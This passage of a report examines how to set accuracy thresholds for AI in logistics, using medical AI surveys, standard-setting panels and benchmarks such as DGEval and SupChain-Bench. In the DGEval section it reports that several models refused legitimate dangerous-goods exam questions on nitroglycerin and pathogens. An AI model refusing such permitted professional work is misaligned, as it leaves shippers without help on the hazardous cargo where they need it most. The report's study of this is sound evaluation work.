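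People make this kind of mistake too. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Experienced planners have probably seen colleagues apply the usual rule to an unusual shipment, so they might write a test item for this mistake even if they know nothing about language models. They are less likely to think of mistakes they have never seen a colleague make.

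## Surveys of how accurate professionals want AI to be

Some researchers have asked professionals directly, without convening a panel, how accurate an AI system must be. Most of these surveys are medical, and several concern software that reads images or heart traces, not language models. Respondents usually had no particular system in mind, so their answers show how well they think AI should do the work. People can judge that without knowing how a model fails.

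### What Swedish physicians and the public demand

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey posted to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the Swedish public. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire covered three tasks: triaging patients with chest pain, triaging patients with a sore throat, and detecting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents were told how well people do now and asked how many cases an AI system should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly.

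These are the results for chest pain.

| | Nurse today | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients needlessly referred, out of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The physicians would accept an AI that missed five emergencies, compared with the nurse's 16, while the public would accept no misses. Both groups also wanted fewer needless referrals. Results for the other two tasks were similar.

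The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* acknowledges that the response rates leave some doubt about how well the results represent the population. The survey's wording may also have led respondents to demand more of AI, because someone who has just read that a nurse catches 84 emergencies may try to improve on that number and feel odd accepting fewer from a machine.

### Why both demands together are hard to meet

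Medical researchers measure the two kinds of error with sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that a system catches, and specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly classes as non-emergencies. The nurse has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 34%. The physicians asked for a sensitivity of 95% and the public for 100%, and both groups asked for a specificity of 50%.

A diagnostic program typically gives each patient a risk score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. Rasmus Arvidsson points out that it is easy to build a system that never misses a serious disease, because it can label every patient as sick.

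*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction* tested one program on 5,031 patients at two settings and found a large trade-off between missed heart attacks and false alarms. The cautious setting caught 97.6% of heart attacks but ruled out a heart attack in only 14% of all patients, which implies a specificity of about 17%. The stricter setting had a specificity of 88.3%, but the published figures imply that it caught only about half of the heart attacks. Neither setting would meet the Swedish physicians' requirements for chest pain, although the two tasks differ slightly.

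The physicians' demands are compatible, since a better program can improve on both figures at once. But adjusting the alarm on an inadequate program is not enough to meet them. Arvidsson and colleagues conclude that the required accuracy exceeds what many existing systems achieve, though newer research is narrowing the gap.

Another problem with the public's demand for 100% accuracy is that no test can confirm it. If a system catches all 300 emergencies in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies and similar research, found people who wanted AI to work "flawlessly", but also researchers who distrusted very high accuracy, presumably because it often means that something is wrong with the test.

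A sensible balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on how common the problem is. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* describes a program that looks for a heart-muscle disease found in about 0.2% to 1.4% of people. The program had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 58%, probably because its designers set it to avoid false alarms, which could overwhelm clinics if it screened large numbers of healthy people.

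If 1% of 10,000 freight bookings contained undeclared dangerous goods, a model that met the Swedish physicians' figures would catch 95 of the 100 bad bookings but also hold up 4,950 good ones. Hardly any company would accept that, so a logistics panel could not simply use the medical figures.

### A percentage or a comparison with specialists

Other surveys asked for a single standard. One followed an error at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen, where a new program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays misclassified its first patient. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) then polled the radiology department at a morning conference. They asked how often human readers, and then AI models, may make mistakes on these X-rays. The average answers from 44 staff were 11.3% for humans and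 6.8% for AI.

The poll was informal. The audience included secretaries and administrators, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers left out a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The staff's answers for AI also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, larger than their average.

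In an earlier test, the program had disagreed with experts on 13% of X-rays, and human readers had disagreed with them on 10% to 14%. The program was therefore about as accurate as the people it would work beside, but made nearly twice as many errors as the staff would accept from AI. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, because experts on knee X-rays also disagree with each other.

In two surveys in Australia, the first of which also covered New Zealand, professionals said how accurate AI should be relative to people instead of giving a percentage. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) collected 632 replies in 2019 from eye specialists, skin specialists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. For disease screening, 64.1% wanted AI to beat the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of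 AI that supports a specialist's own diagnosis. Response rates ranged from 5.1% to 20.4%, so the replies may overrepresent people with strong views.

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that put a similar question to Australian dermatologists and got 122 replies, a response rate of 16.2%. The options ran from "superior to the best" dermatologist down to "equivalent to the worst". For diagnostic support, 52% wanted AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, compared with 63% of the dermatologists in the 2019 survey. Part of that fall comes from counting eight people who skipped the question. Among those who answered, the figure was 56%.

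In the same survey, 41% of respondents said they lacked the experience to judge how accurate current AI tools are. Nearly all of them must still have said how accurate AI should be, since only eight people left that question blank.

French cardiologists were less demanding than the Australian respondents. Bouali, Domart and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, surveyed 756 professionals, including 440 cardiologists. Among the cardiologists, 48% would accept AI that matched the average clinician, 28% wanted it to match experts and 7% wanted it to outperform them. Nurses, technicians and other allied staff were stricter, and 21% of them wanted AI to outperform experts. The respondents were fairly young and recruited largely online, which may explain some of the difference from the Australian results.

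| Survey | What it asked for | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arvidsson and colleagues | Misses and needless referrals out of 100, with human figures given | 95% sensitivity (physicians) or 100% (public), 50% specificity |
| Lenskjold and colleagues | Acceptable percentage of errors | 6.8% on average |
| Scheetz and colleagues | Comparison with specialists | 80.1% want better than average for diagnostic support |
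| Partridge and colleagues | Comparison with dermatologists | 52% want at least the best for diagnostic support |
| Bouali and colleagues | Comparison with clinicians | 48% of cardiologists accept average |

A company can compare a model's test results directly with the Swedish or Danish figures. To use "as good as the best specialist" as a threshold, it must first measure the specialists, and identifying the best one is hard. Suppose 20 freight planners each get 90% of bookings right in the long run, and the company tests each of them on 100 bookings. The top scorer will get about 95 right by luck alone. If the company adopts that score as its standard, the model will have to be more accurate than any of the planners is in the long run.

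There is little evidence from outside medicine. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to professionals, reports that 91% of its respondents think AI should meet higher accuracy standards than humans. Its 2025 survey covered 2,275 people in fields such as law, tax and global trade, according to Insightful Accountant's *Thomson Reuters Report shows Tax Firms without AI will fall behind* (2025). Global trade is the closest field to logistics in any of these surveys, but "higher than humans" doesn't give a company a specific accuracy figure to use.

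### Working out the requirement from how people use AI

Another approach is to decide how many wrong decisions are tolerable and calculate how accurate the AI must be. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, did this with a simulation. If *A* is the AI's accuracy and *R* is how often a nurse follows its advice, then

error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*)

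In the simulation, nurses rely on the AI more when it is more accurate, when the task is complex and when they have little experience. For a novice on a complex task, the share of the AI's advice that is followed (*R*) is roughly 0.67 + 0.30*A*, where *A* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the novice follows its advice about 94% of the time, and the error rate is 0.94 × 0.10, or 9.4%.

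| | Accuracy needed for under 10% errors | Accuracy needed for under 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Novice nurse, complex task | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Nurse with ten years' experience, simple task | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Tajima warns that these are "illustrative model outputs", not standards derived from nursing. The data on reliance came from online workers who used a program to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds, because the data could not show them.

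The basic formula also assumes that a nurse who overrules the AI is always right. When Tajima dropped that assumption, the results for experienced nurses on simple tasks changed completely. If those nurses are right no more than 70% of the time on their own, even a perfect AI cannot bring the error rate below 10%, because the nurses overrule too much good advice.

For novices on complex tasks, the simulation's answer of 0.89 is almost the same as the 0.90 given by simple subtraction, which is the accuracy needed to keep errors below 10% if people always follow the AI. The same subtraction applies to a model that books freight without anyone checking. The simulation is more informative when people do check the AI's output, but in either case someone still has to decide that a 10% error rate is tolerable. Tajima chose that target as an example.

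It seems reasonable to accept lower accuracy from AI when a person reviews its work. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* suggests an accuracy of about 60% to 70% for drafts that a clinician always reviews and 75% to 85% for finding evidence to support a clinician's decision, though it too describes its figures as illustrative. However, the specialists in the 2019 survey wanted AI that would advise a specialist to be more accurate than AI that would screen patients. They may have been thinking about usefulness, since a second opinion is of little help if it is worse than one's own. Some members of a logistics panel could likewise judge by usefulness and others by safety, unless the organisers say which the threshold is for.

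### Whether a stricter standard for machines is a bias

Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that part of the gap in their poll is due to simple mistrust. Staff forgive colleagues they know and like, but don't feel the same goodwill towards a program. They doubt that the first patient's misdiagnosis would have caused the same fuss if a person had made it.

This double standard can do harm. Suppose an AI program misreads 9% of X-rays and the human readers misread 11.3%. A hospital that held the program to the staff's 6.8% limit would reject it, and 23 more X-rays per 1,000 would be misread. Even a program slightly less accurate than the human readers might be worth having if it freed scarce radiologists for harder cases. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* similarly argues in its introduction that modest accuracy can still save resources and give more people access to care.

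People may also care less about who makes the decision than their answers to direct questions suggest. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* reports a study in which patients with this eye disease ranked combinations of features, which forced them to make trade-offs. Several wrote that AI should not be used at all. But in the rankings, the error rate and a second check mattered much more than whether a human or an AI decided, and whether the checker was human made almost no difference.

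However, there are good reasons to hold an unfamiliar system to a higher standard. Hospitals know from long experience what mistakes radiologists make, but a new program may make mistakes that nobody has thought to look for. Lenskjold and colleagues add that approved medical programs are usually "locked", so they read the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one and repeat mistakes that a new colleague would learn from. Doctors also worry about being liable for a machine's error, one of the top three concerns in the 2019 survey.

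Limited testing also justifies some extra strictness. If a model makes ten errors in 200 trial bookings, its measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. A company that can tolerate 9% would therefore be sensible to require a measured rate of 5% or less. The gap between the two figures should shrink as the company tests more. A company that was strict only because it disliked machines would keep its standard high however much evidence it gathered.

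A lower overall error limit, however, protects poorly against repeated mistakes, because the remaining errors can still all involve dangerous cargo. The case for treating models differently from people is therefore stronger than the case for the particular figures in these surveys. The surveys also do not show which motive prevailed, since the Danish poll, for example, did not ask people to explain their answers.

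### What a panel can do that a survey cannot

One clear advantage of the surveys over an Angoff panel is that respondents answer separately and can come from a random sample, as in Sweden. But respondents judge a whole task at once, while an Angoff judge rates each item separately and can set a higher standard for some items than for others. A Swedish physician who allows five missed emergencies in 100 cannot say that some of those misses would be much worse than others.

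Survey respondents also don't have to explain their answers. The Danish researchers treated the person who would accept an 80% error rate from AI as a statistical outlier. On a panel, that person would have had to give a reason, and the other panellists might have learned that the person had misread the question or knew something useful.

Survey respondents can also ask for perfection without having to defend their answer. A panel that sets a mark no model can reach will usually see that result and have to defend it to whoever commissioned the work. Its members know that somebody will act on their number, but they do not carry the final responsibility. When Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked the Danish public to weigh up features of medical AI, the most important was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report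 2026* (2026), 47% of professionals said that final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work lies with the individual professional. In a freight office, that would be the planner who approved the booking, who may have had no say in the passing score.

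## Language models measured against human pass marks in logistics and other trades

A company can use a pass mark that an examining body already applies to people instead of convening its own panel to set a threshold. Many researchers do this when they give professional exams to language models. The most useful example for logistics is a test on shipping dangerous goods by sea, because the published results include scores for each job role as well as a total.

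### A test on dangerous goods at sea

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code sets the rules for carrying hazardous cargo by sea. It is hundreds of pages long, and its central table, the Dangerous Goods List, has more than 3,000 entries. Its stowage rules cover where on a ship a cargo may go, for example only on deck, or away from living quarters and sources of heat. Its segregation rules specify the distance or barrier required between incompatible cargoes.

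*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) introduced DGEval, the first test of how well language models know the Code. All but one of the researchers work for NCB Hazcheck, the software and training arm of the National Cargo Bureau (NCB), a non-profit organisation that inspects cargo. They ran 13 models on the test in April and May 2026 and published it in August. They ran many of the models at several "thinking" levels, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, so there are 35 sets of results.

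DGEval has 1,678 questions in four sections. In the main runs, the models had to answer from memory, without web search.

| Section | Questions | What the model has to do | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 520 | Answer questions from NCB's online courses | 65.7% | 95.8% |
| Open questions | 360 | Answer course questions without seeing any options | 59.1% | 86.5% |
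| Lookup | 485 | Recall details from the Dangerous Goods List | 54.9% | 89.6% |
| Regulatory recall | 313 | Name the section of the Code that contains the answer | 14.2% | 36.8% |

The course questions cover 20 subjects. Two of NCB's experts rated each subject from 1 to 10 for how dangerous mistakes in it would be, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. General provisions got a 4, stowage a 9, and segregation inside a container a 10. Each subject then counted towards the total in proportion to its rating.

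DGEval comes closest to an Angoff panel in having experts decide how much each subject should count. These experts judged what the work requires, but they did not say how well a model must do on any subject.

### The pass mark and the human average

The pass mark for NCB's online courses is 75%. Thomas and colleagues do not report how NCB set that mark. It could have come from an Angoff panel or simply be a round number, so readers cannot tell what kind of candidate a score of 75% is supposed to represent.

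The researchers estimated the average human score from the platform's records. These give an average of 88.4%, which is too high because people can retake a test as often as they like and the platform does not record scores below 75%. Counting only first attempts lowered the average to 87.7%. To estimate the missing low scores, the researchers treated the 11.1% of passing candidates who had perfect scores as a separate group, fitted a curve (a beta distribution) to the other passing scores, and extended the curve below 75%.

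By this estimate, about 21.4% of people fall short of the pass mark. The perfect scorers are then 11.1% of the remaining 78.6%, or about 8.7% of everyone. The curve has an average of 8.91/(8.91 + 1.93), or 82.2%, so the overall average is

(0.913 × 82.2%) + (0.087 × 100%) ≈ 83.8%

This is a rough figure, because it depends on the shape of the curve in a range where the researchers had no scores. They regard it as an upper bound, since people take the tests straight after the course material. The candidates also range from newcomers to experienced staff, so 83.8% does not represent any particular level of competence.

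It also doesn't show how often people get real shipments right. On the job they can consult the Code, which should make them more accurate, but they also work under pressure and sometimes with poor information. Schuler (2026), in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*, reports that government inspectors found safety deficiencies in more than a tenth of the cargo units they checked in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of cargo, and inspectors may well choose units that look suspicious.

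The comparison between people and models is also a little uneven. The models' scores give more weight to dangerous subjects, while the human average does not. The platform drops any assessment score below 75%, so a person apparently has to reach that mark on each assessment. The researchers compared the same mark with each model's total over all 20 subjects, so the models could make up for a weak subject in a way that people could not.

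### What a single mark of 75% would decide

Ten of the 35 configurations reached 75% on the multiple-choice section. Six of the ten also beat the human average: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at all three thinking levels and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every level except "none". Nobody appears to have published DGEval results for newer models, so current models may do better.

Thomas and colleagues also calculated multiple-choice scores for the four job roles that NCB trains people for, using the subjects relevant to each role. These are the scores of four models at their highest thinking level.

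| Model | All subjects | Freight forwarder | Packer | Ship loader | Ship operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.8% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.1% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 73.2% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 84.4% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 81.7% | 85.4% | 71.7% | 71.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes overall but falls short on the material for ship loaders and ship operators. Claude Opus 4.7 fails overall but scores higher than Sonnet on the material for packers and ship loaders. A company that wanted help with packing and relied on the overall mark would choose the weaker model for that work. Of the 25 configurations that failed overall, 11 scored at least 75% on the packers' material.

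The single pass mark worked better for strong models. Eight of the ten configurations that passed overall also reached 75% for every role, so requiring a pass in each role would have changed only two results. Most of the misleading results came from models close to the pass mark, which a company should check more carefully anyway.

Each role's score is also only as useful as the list of subjects it is based on. NCB's list for packers covers general provisions, classification, packing, and marks and documents. It leaves out segregation inside a container, which NCB assigns to ship loaders and operators. But Thomas and colleagues point out that packing incompatible goods together raises the risk for everyone who handles the container afterwards. Opus's 85.4% is therefore weak evidence that it would warn a packer against this mistake.

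The danger weights do not solve the problem either. The experts' ratings add up to 147, and the four subjects with stowage or segregation in their titles account for 34 of that. A model that got every question in those four subjects wrong and all the others right would score 113/147, or 76.9%, and pass. No model was that lopsided, but the average score over all configurations was only about 50% for stowage and for segregation on board ships, compared with 82% to 85% for the easiest subjects, such as classification procedures and documentation.

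The lookup section shows an even larger gap within one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on hazard classes and UN numbers (the four-digit codes that identify dangerous goods) but only 51.5% on stowage codes, which specify where to put a cargo and how to handle it. Readers could not infer the low stowage score from the model's 95.8% on multiple choice.

Gemini's 51.5% on stowage codes lowered its lookup score by only about 1.3 points, because NCB's experts rated the codes 2 out of 10 for importance, which makes them 2.6% of the score. The researchers also used these weights to choose how many questions to ask about each kind of detail, which implies only about a dozen on stowage codes. With so few questions, the model's true success rate on the codes could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

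Oddly, the experts also gave stowage a 9 as a course subject but stowage codes a 2 as an entry in the list. They may have had good reasons, since the list also contains the hazard class, on which much else depends. But the gap shows that experts can weight the same topic very differently depending on what they compare it with.

### The case against an overall score

DGEval also has a composite score, the simple average of the four sections. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 75% on it, scoring 77.1% at its highest thinking level. Opus scores 63.7% and Sonnet 54.8%, although Sonnet did better on the multiple-choice section.

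Thomas and colleagues argue that companies should not use a composite score alone to decide whether to deploy a model. They write that a model scoring 80% overall could still be unreliable where mistakes do the most harm. They want companies to look at scores for the particular task, require trained staff to approve every decision, and test again whenever a model changes.

Their results support this well. They go further and say that human oversight should remain until models consistently score 100% in all operationally sensitive areas, because anything less means breaking the rules on some shipments. This is harder to defend, because human checkers make mistakes too. If a model working alone made fewer dangerous mistakes than a planner consulting the Code, insisting on 100% could make shipping less safe. The DGEval results don't show that a model can do this, because the test did not include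 planners who were allowed to look things up.

NCB also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its announcement, NCB (2026) sensibly recommends checking AI answers against the published Code or using them together with automated compliance systems such as its own product, Hazcheck Validate.

### Failures that a panel might not expect

Some models refused to answer certain questions, which would probably have surprised a panel of dangerous-goods specialists. Both Claude models refused four, on topics including pathogens, inhalation toxicity and the chemical dibromomethane. GPT-5.5 refused questions on dibromomethane and nitroglycerin. The models' safety training presumably makes them treat such questions as possible requests for help with weapons or poisons.

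A human candidate who knows how to ship nitroglycerin has no reason to refuse an exam question about it, so an Angoff judge would not lower an estimate to allow for refusals. A handful of refusals barely affects a score based on hundreds of questions. But a company that ships substances like nitroglycerin would find that the model fails on the cargo where the company most needs help.

A model trained on maritime rules did no better than a general one on multiple choice. LLaMarine, which its developers adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 using maritime regulatory text, scored 35.7%, compared with 36.3% for the general-purpose Llama 3.3 of the same size.

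The models were also bad at identifying which section of the Code an answer comes from. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got nearly all the multiple-choice questions right, named the correct section only 36.8% of the time. People might also do badly at this from memory, but there is no human score for comparison. These errors still matter if staff are expected to check a model's work, because a correct answer with the wrong reference takes longer to verify.

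### How the conditions of the test change the result

Staff who consult a chatbot usually ask open questions, so DGEval's second section is closer to real use than the first. The same 75% mark reverses the result for the two Claude models in this section, where Opus passes with 78.8% and Sonnet fails with 62.1%. Only seven of the 35 configurations pass.

But NCB set the 75% pass mark for multiple-choice questions, most of which have four options. A candidate who knows two thirds of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 75%. On open questions, where guessing rarely helps, the same candidate would score about 67%. If the pass mark were 67%, 17 configurations would pass instead of seven. Neither mark comes from a panel that looked at the open questions.

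The marking of the open questions is also less certain. In the benchmark, an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Two experts reviewed a sample of the model's assessments; one largely agreed with 74% of them and the other with 71%. However, the assessments they reviewed rated the quality of answers from 1 to 5, which is a slightly different task from the benchmark grading.

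Web search made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others for the three smaller models tested, which ran with little or no thinking.

| Model | Multiple choice, without and with search | Lookup, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.6%, then 53.2% | 32.2%, then 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.9%, then 72.2% | 67.9%, then 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9%, then 51.0% | 63.7%, then 69.3% |

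With search, two of the three models would go from failing to passing a 75% mark on lookups, but all three would still fail the multiple-choice exam. Search also made Sonnet's lookups 538 times as expensive. A company therefore needs to test a model with the tools it will have at work, even though the human pass mark comes from an exam people take from memory.

The score also depends on the thinking level. Sonnet scored 57.9% on multiple choice with no thinking and 75.5% with the maximum, while the cost of 1,000 questions rose from $0.70 to $15.91 and the time from 42 minutes to almost five hours. If a company tested Sonnet at the maximum and then used a cheaper setting, the pass would not show that the model was good enough at that setting.

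Finally, the researchers asked each question only once per configuration. On a test of 520 questions, chance would typically move a score near 75% up or down by about two points (√(0.75 × 0.25/520) ≈ 0.019). Sonnet passed by half a point, so it could easily have failed on a similar set of questions.

Scores on warehousing exams have varied enough between attempts to change whether a language model passed. For *Can ChatGPT Solve Undergraduate Exams from Warehousing Studies?* (2025), researchers at TU Dortmund University gave three exams to OpenAI models in November 2024. Some prompts told the model to act as a logistics expert or student, and each combination of model and prompt was tested three times on each exam. On the hardest exam, where the pass mark was 24 out of 60, GPT-4o without such an instruction scored 25, 23 and 24.5. Four of the seven combinations passed that exam on some attempts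 and failed it on others.

### Passing a logistics exam and doing logistics work

The models passed 46 of the 60 exam attempts in the warehousing study. They passed all 21 attempts at an exam on warehouse software, 17 of 18 at a first exam on material flow (how goods move through a warehouse), and 8 of 21 at a second.

The pass mark was only 40%. On the first material-flow exam, the 17 successful attempts scored between 40% and 50%, even though the models got no points on one of the three calculation problems. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably work out the size of a storage system, which is basic to planning a warehouse. Human students can also pass with a similar weakness, but 69 of the 74 who took this exam passed, and on average they got better grades than the models.

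One person marked all the answers. The models are two years old, and current ones are much better at mathematics. But with a 40% pass mark, a newer model could still pass despite a large weakness, just as these passed despite poor calculation.

In *CSCBench*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared language models' general supply-chain knowledge with their knowledge of particular trades. They tested four models, which they identify only as DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen, on more than 2,300 multiple-choice questions. On material from three professional qualifications, the models averaged between 84% and 92%. On freight agreements for dry-bulk cargo, they scored between 29% and 48%.

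Part of that gap comes from how the researchers wrote the questions. They rewrote the wrong options to resemble the right answer more closely in the trade-specific questions, but not in the qualification questions. However, they also made this change to questions on iron ore and soybeans, and the models still scored between 63% and 75% on those, so harder options probably do not explain the whole drop on freight. Some freight questions also had missing options, which makes the lowest scores less reliable.

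The errors would worry a trader. In one case, a model confused two neighbouring limits on how much moisture soybeans can contain and still be deliverable under a contract. A trader might expect that mistake from a newcomer, but not from a candidate who had scored 90% on a professional qualification.

Knowing the rules is also different from carrying out a long task. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested both. Models answered 435 questions about supply chains, then worked on tasks in a simulated order database, such as finding out why an order had failed. The longest tasks took more than 30 steps. The models received an expert-written procedure for these tasks in one version of the test but not in the other.

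| Model | Knowledge questions | Tasks without the procedure | Tasks with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.9% | 46.9% | 86.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 66.7% | 26.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 84.7% |

The four models' knowledge scores are within three points of each other. GPT-4.1 has the highest knowledge score of all the models tested, but on tasks with the procedure its score was about a fifth of GPT-5's. These models would look almost identical under a pass mark based on the knowledge questions.

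Guan and colleagues found that several models stopped partway through a task even when instructed to continue. The tasks only required models to retrieve the right information, so they do not show whether a model would make good decisions with it. The models are also fairly old, and current ones can complete much longer tasks, but a company would still have to check whether exam scores predict which models finish the work.

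### Borrowed marks in other trades

Researchers in other fields have also applied human pass marks to language models, and some drew much stronger conclusions from a pass than others. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, tested models on the exams for 14 Korean professional licences. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, used questions from cybersecurity certificates. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 30 sample exams from an international body that certifies software testers.

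| Source | Borrowed mark | Main result | What the researchers took a pass to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Usually 40% in each subject and 60% on average | The most successful model passed 12 of 14 licences | Expertise to support work that requires a licence |
| Keppler and colleagues | 80% | Top models passed on Cisco networking, but none scored above 62.4% on one set of Fortinet questions | Knowledge at the level of a human expert |
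| Ul Haq and Cabot | 65% | Two of 60 models passed all 30 exams | Enough knowledge to do software testing tasks |

Keppler and colleagues describe 80% both as the minimum competence expected of a certified professional and as a "human expert baseline". These are very different standards, since a pass mark is the score expected of someone who only just qualifies.

They also took their questions from websites where people share exam questions, not from the exams the mark was meant for. They acknowledge that users tend to post the difficult or surprising ones. If these questions are harder than the official ones, 80% is too strict a mark, and a model that scores 62.4% may be closer to passing than it looks.

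Some official pass marks are scaled scores rather than percentages. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) tests models on certification exams in privacy and AI governance, which require a scaled score of 300 out of 500. It estimates that this corresponds to between 66% and 83% of questions answered correctly. A model that scores 75% could therefore be well above or well below the pass mark.

The models also often take only part of the exam. Ul Haq and Cabot left out the essay questions, which test whether a candidate can evaluate options and develop new solutions. Hong and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. A human who earns one of these licences may also have had to write essays or interpret images, so the model and the human have not passed the same exam.

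Ul Haq and Cabot also treat their results as a guide to which models people can use. They write that among the smallest models, only the GPT-5 versions "can be used", although those models failed five of the 30 exams. They do advise choosing a model partly on cost and computing needs, but an exam without essays or actual testing work is weak evidence that a model is fit for the job.

A high total score is not enough to pass the Korean licensing exams, which also set minimum scores for individual subjects. OpenAI's o1 answered 78.1% of the questions correctly and passed 10 licences, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answered 77.7% correctly and passed 12. Three other models scored over 85% on the pharmacist exam but failed because they missed the minimum on its law subject. All three would have passed if the exam had required only an average of 60%.

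Most of the models also failed the exam for customs brokers, the Korean licence closest to logistics. Among the models with published weights, only DeepSeek R1 and EXAONE 4.0 32B passed. Hong and colleagues attribute the weakness in legal subjects to differences in law between countries. A freight specialist would probably be less surprised by the customs results than by a model doing so well on medicines and so badly on the law about them.

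Minimum scores set for people may be too low to catch a strong model's weak subjects. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applies the Korean medical licensing rule, which requires 40% in each part and 60% overall, to the 2022 and 2023 exams. All five proprietary models passed both exams. On the 2023 exam, GPT-5 mini scored 95.2% on one part and 70% on another, though the weaker part had only 20 questions. Both scores are well above 40%, so the minimum does not reveal the gap between them.

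Pass marks can also be low enough to make a modest result sound impressive. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) measures models against pass marks of 40% for each exam and 50% for a group of exams. GPT-4o averaged between 53.6% and 55.3% at the three levels of the qualification. Those averages are above both marks, but a firm that let GPT-4o work unsupervised because of them would be relying on a model that got almost half the questions wrong.

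Researchers who tested a model on the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators were more careful. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), they note that results on medical and bar exams are usually reported as a single pass or percentile, whereas they gave separate scores. They conclude that adapting a model to this field is feasible, but decline to claim that theirs matches models that have passed medical or law exams.

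## Ways to inform the panel and change the passing rule

A company that wants a better threshold than a borrowed pass mark can tell its judges more about the model or change the rule that turns their ratings into a decision. The evidence for the six changes below comes from human exams and from people who build or grade AI systems.

### Showing judges the model's results

The organisers can run the model many times on every item and show the judges its success rates between two rounds of ratings. Judges who assumed that the model always copies container numbers correctly might learn that it does so only 80% of the time. This corrects wrong guesses about how the model performs on the test items, but it can't reveal failures that none of the items trigger.

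Judges shown figures on model performance would probably use them, since judges of human exams often changed their ratings even when the data were false. Whether they should use the figures depends on what the organisers have asked. If judges are estimating how a barely acceptable model would do, they need results from several models of different quality, because the model under test may be much better or worse than barely acceptable. If they are saying how often a model ought to get an item right, they have no reason to change their answer because a particular model does badly.

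The danger is that the standard drifts towards whatever the model achieves. Suppose a panel requires a success rate *r* on some items, the model achieves *m*, and the judges move a fraction *w* of the way towards *m* each time they see its results. After *k* viewings, the gap between the requirement and the model's performance is

(1 − *w*)ᵏ × (*r* − *m*)

In the following example of 20 segregation items, the panel starts at 95%, the model gets each item right 70% of the time, and the judges move halfway each time.

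| Times the judges have seen the results | Requirement per item | Cut score out of 20, rounded up | Model's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 1% |
| 1 | 82.5% | 17 | 11% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 16 | 24% |

The model's chance of passing rises from 1% to 24%, although neither the model nor the cargo has changed. One safeguard is to record the judges' requirements before they see any results, then let them lower a rating only for reasons related to the work. For example, they could lower a rating because a question has two defensible answers, but not because no model gets it right. The results would still help the panel find faulty items and decide which topics need their own minimum.

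### Judging real outputs

Specialists can also sort the model's actual work into acceptable and unacceptable instead of making predictions. This is the contrasting-groups method, which *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* applied to a clinical skills test for students. Assessors scored each student on a checklist and immediately judged the performance a pass or a fail. The researchers set the cut score where the two groups' score curves crossed.

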